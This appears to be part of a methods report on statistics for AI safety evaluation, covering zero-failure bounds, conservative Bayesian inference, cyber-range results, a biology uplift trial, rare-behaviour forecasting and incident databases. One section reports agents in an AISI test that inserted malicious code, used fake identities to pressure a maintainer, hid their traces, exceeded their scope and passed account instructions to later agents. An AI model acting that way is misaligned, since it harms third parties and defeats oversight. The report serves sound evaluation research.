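Over a million uses, the first analyst would expect about 9,800 failures and the second about 900. Before any testing, the second analyst's prior gives a 66% probability to failure rates below one in a thousand, even though its mean is 1%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a guide to assessing automated vehicles, describes the uniform prior as a common choice in safety work and its starting mean of one half as generally conservative.

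Upper bounds can also create a false trend. If the evaluator runs the next model 500 times, again without a failure, the uniform-prior bound falls from 2.9% to 0.6%. The new model looks five times as safe only because it was tested more.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars often have no failures to learn from. They have developed conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require them to choose a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then reports the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

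Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a single belief: with confidence θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. (They also set a tiny lower limit on the rate.) The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n runs without failure, that the rate is below a less demanding bound p. In the worst-case prior, all of the probability θ sits exactly at ε and all the rest sits just above p. The rates just above p are the unacceptable ones that testing takes longest to rule out. The assessor's confidence after the test is then at least

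θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

The table applies this to the 100 runs without failure, with an engineering goal of 0.1%.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence afterwards that it is at most 3% | At most 1% | At most 3%, if the runs count as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 22% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% | 71% | 64% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 94% |
| Uniform prior, for comparison | 95% | 64% | 47% |

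The uniform prior is not always the cautious choice, because it puts most of its probability on very high failure rates, which a few successful runs rule out. A sceptic who starts out 10% confident that the goal is met should be much less reassured by the 100 runs than someone with a uniform prior.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for vehicles. They calculated how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. Human drivers had about one fatality per 92 million miles. A RAND study that used no prior put the distance at 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

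Under these beliefs, no amount of testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal. The worst-case prior also depends on the quantity of interest, so a prior that is conservative for an upper bound may be too optimistic for the expected failure rate. The most important limitation is that someone has to justify θ. Assessors of conventional software can ask how many similar systems with similar checks later turned out to be safe, but frontier AI models have a much shorter record. The formula is still useful for calculating how much prior confidence a claim requires, so that readers can judge whether that confidence is believable. For example, to claim a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence after 100 clean runs, an evaluator must already have been about 88% confident that the rate was at most 0.1%.

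New releases make the problem harder. If a manufacturer updates a car's software after the car has completed the 69 million miles, the old record still counts in full only if the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a fatality. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, because the assessor has no separate evidence that the new version meets the engineering goal. An AI developer who cites an earlier model's clean record faces the same difficulty.

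When failures are correlated, further successful runs can even reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to failures that come in clusters, for instance because one failure corrupts the software's internal state. They found that this reduction eventually occurs if the assessor's initial confidence is too low. For example, suppose one system fails independently in 0.1% of runs, and another fails in 10%, but always in bursts much longer than the test. Both have about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without failure. For 1,000 runs, the chance is still about 90% for the second system but only 37% for the first, so 1,000 runs without failure are evidence that the system is the less reliable one.

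One practical response is to deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that limits early use of a vehicle and expands it as safe operation raises the conservative estimate.

### Whether 6 in 10 is better than 3 in 10

When failures or successes do occur, there may still be too few to show a change. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. An early checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

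With uniform priors, the two completion rates have the posteriors Beta(4,8) and Beta(7,5). Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing a few thousand pairs of values from two such posteriors and counting how often the second is higher. There is also an exact formula for the probability that the earlier checkpoint is the better one:

Σ B(7 + i, 13) / ((8 + i) × B(1 + i, 8) × B(7, 5)), for i = 0 to 3

Here B(x, y) is the beta function, which for whole numbers equals (x − 1)!(y − 1)!/(x + y − 1)!. The four terms are 0.0065, 0.0183, 0.0314 and 0.0429. They add up to 0.099, so the probability of a true rise is 90%. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60.

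The 90% probability depends on the priors. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a one-sided P value of 0.185 for the same results. Bowyer and colleagues note that this corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors, which would put the probability of a rise at 82%. Uniform priors also assign zero probability to the two checkpoints being equally good. If an analyst starts with even odds that nothing has changed, and otherwise uses uniform priors, the probability of a rise is only 48%.

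Other results make a real improvement more likely. The later checkpoint completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the later version as much stronger and the early one as close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The number of steps completed would be more informative than pass/fail scoring, under which an attempt that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 2. The early checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Using completions alone, AISI would need a little over 50 attempts per checkpoint to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% at the usual significance level. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

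### Nineteen actions that were not nineteen events

In July 2026, AISI ran agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Many of the actions followed from one another. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The later steps depended on the first. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 fell in only nine of its 43 runs, compared with about 14 if they had been scattered at random.

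The run is therefore a better unit of analysis than the action. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. If the 43 runs carry as much information as half that many independent runs, the interval widens to between 9% and 42%.

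The other five models took no such actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. For a model with nine clean runs, the uniform-prior upper bound is 26%, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. The results therefore can't show that any one of these models is less prone to this behaviour than Mythos 5.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. AISI now plans tighter network controls and live monitoring. If the next test produces fewer unsanctioned actions, the controls may be the cause rather than any change in the models. To separate the two explanations, AISI would need to run an old model under the new controls.

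### A biology trial with few successes

Evaluators can also test whether AI makes people more capable of something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

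The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference was not significant, but AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI. Of the 22 intermediate steps, there were 21 that people with AI reached more often.

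After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks, with partial pooling across tasks and allowance for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

With uniform priors, the primary outcome alone would give only a 36% probability that AI helps. That figure concerns finishing the whole sequence, while the pooled model's figure concerns an average task. The pooled model uses far more data, but the researchers chose it after the planned analysis had proved uninformative. Its estimate of how much the effect of AI varies between tasks is also based on only five tasks, so the prior for that variation probably matters. The estimate of 1.42 is reasonable evidence against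 a very large average effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence of any effect.

A single trial can't show a trend. If a second trial with newer models were equally precise and had independent errors, its estimated effect would have to be about 2.4 times the first trial's, or roughly 3.5, before a 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Using the same tasks in both trials would help, because some of the errors would cancel out. Extrapolating from biology benchmarks is a poor substitute for a second trial, since models already outperformed experts on some of them when the first trial found little benefit for novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because users with better tools or more skill could get more help from the same models.

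### From a thousand queries to a deployment

A test of a thousand queries can easily miss behaviour that appears once a model answers millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, gets more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. If a query fails to produce dangerous instructions on one attempt, its elicitation probability could still be one in a million or one in a hundred.

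Their method forecasts the largest elicitation probability in a bigger set of queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or, for a specific response, by reading its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
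4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Along the line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the most dangerous query in a hundred and 10⁻⁴ for the most dangerous in a thousand. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more reductions by a third bring it to 1.78, so the forecast for the most dangerous query in 100,000 is about 1.7%. If the value for one in a thousand were three times lower or higher, the forecast would be 0.3% or 6.1%, so small errors in the test lead to considerably larger errors in the forecast.

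Jones and colleagues also forecast how often queries exceed a given elicitation probability, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 63%.

They checked the worst-query forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries and the aggregate-risk forecasts against sets of up to 500,000. The table compares the forecasts' average errors, in powers of ten, with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These errors are for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information.

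| Forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues' method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It therefore overestimates risk more often than it underestimates it, but a developer who relied on it would still be falsely reassured in about a third of cases.

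The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, although answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in practice. In all their tests, Jones and colleagues assumed that deployment queries resemble the evaluation queries. They did not test what happens when attackers change their queries after one fails, as real attackers do. They also did not check forecasts for millions or billions of queries, or give uncertainty intervals for them. When comparing two releases, an analyst should use the same queries for both and treat a tenfold difference in forecast risk as weak evidence of a change.

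Measuring very small elicitation probabilities by sampling responses takes a lot of compute, and newer methods need less. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then reweights the results. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10 in the unsafe version and 1 in 10,000 in the original, each time it is sampled it counts as a thousandth of a response. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model, but regularly shift sampling towards partly written responses that seem more likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes estimating a probability directly, as these methods do, from forecasting how risk grows with scale. These methods could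 still supply the probabilities that such a forecast needs.

### Counting reported incidents

Incident databases are the most direct evidence of real-world harm, but they count reports rather than incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the database's maintainers have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope.

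The pass rates of the filters multiply, so modest changes in each can look like a steep trend in incidents. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur every year and half of those that reach each of six filters pass it. The database then records about 16. If the pass rate at each filter rises to 60%, it records about 47, nearly three times as many, although the number of incidents hasn't changed. The reports alone determine only the product of the true number of incidents and the share reported. To divide a rise between the two, an analyst needs other evidence or a prior.

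Incident reporting can increase or decrease over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, notes that public attention to AI raises the number of reports at the same time as usage grows, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Companies also disclose more incidents when they invest in detection. One product can generate many entries, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found for incidents involving children, so a jump in the count may come from a single faulty product. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event.

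Comparisons across countries are especially unreliable. The AI Incident Database, one of the main collections, relies almost exclusively on English-language media reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Reviewers also differ in what they count as an AI incident, a problem that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) proposes to reduce with regular audits.

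Suppose two countries each have 100 incidents a year, and a database captures 40% of them in the first country and 5% in the second. The database then starts collecting news in the second country's language and captures 20% of the incidents there. The recorded total rises from 45 to 60, an apparent increase of a third, and incidents in the second country seem to have quadrupled. A neighbourhood prior of the kind used in disease mapping would add to the error by raising the estimates for nearby countries too. The analyst should show each country separately, mark the date when collection changed, and estimate the trend only from sources that the database covered throughout.

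*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes three corrections from disease monitoring. It divides incidents by a measure of exposure, such as the number of users, so that growing use isn't mistaken for growing risk per use. It also adjusts for reporting delays, because some recent incidents haven't been reported yet. If 60% of incidents are usually reported within three months, 30 reports for the latest quarter suggest that about 50 incidents occurred. Finally, it uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from bursts of public attention. But serious incidents also attract attention, so the model may attribute a real rise in harm to publicity.

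Overlap between databases can help estimate how many incidents are missing. If one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both, the second contains 20% of the first's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 200/0.2, or 1,000. But two databases that draw on the same English-language news will overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimated total too low. Repeating the calculation every year would help show whether the share of incidents recorded is changing, as long as the dependence between the databases stays the same.
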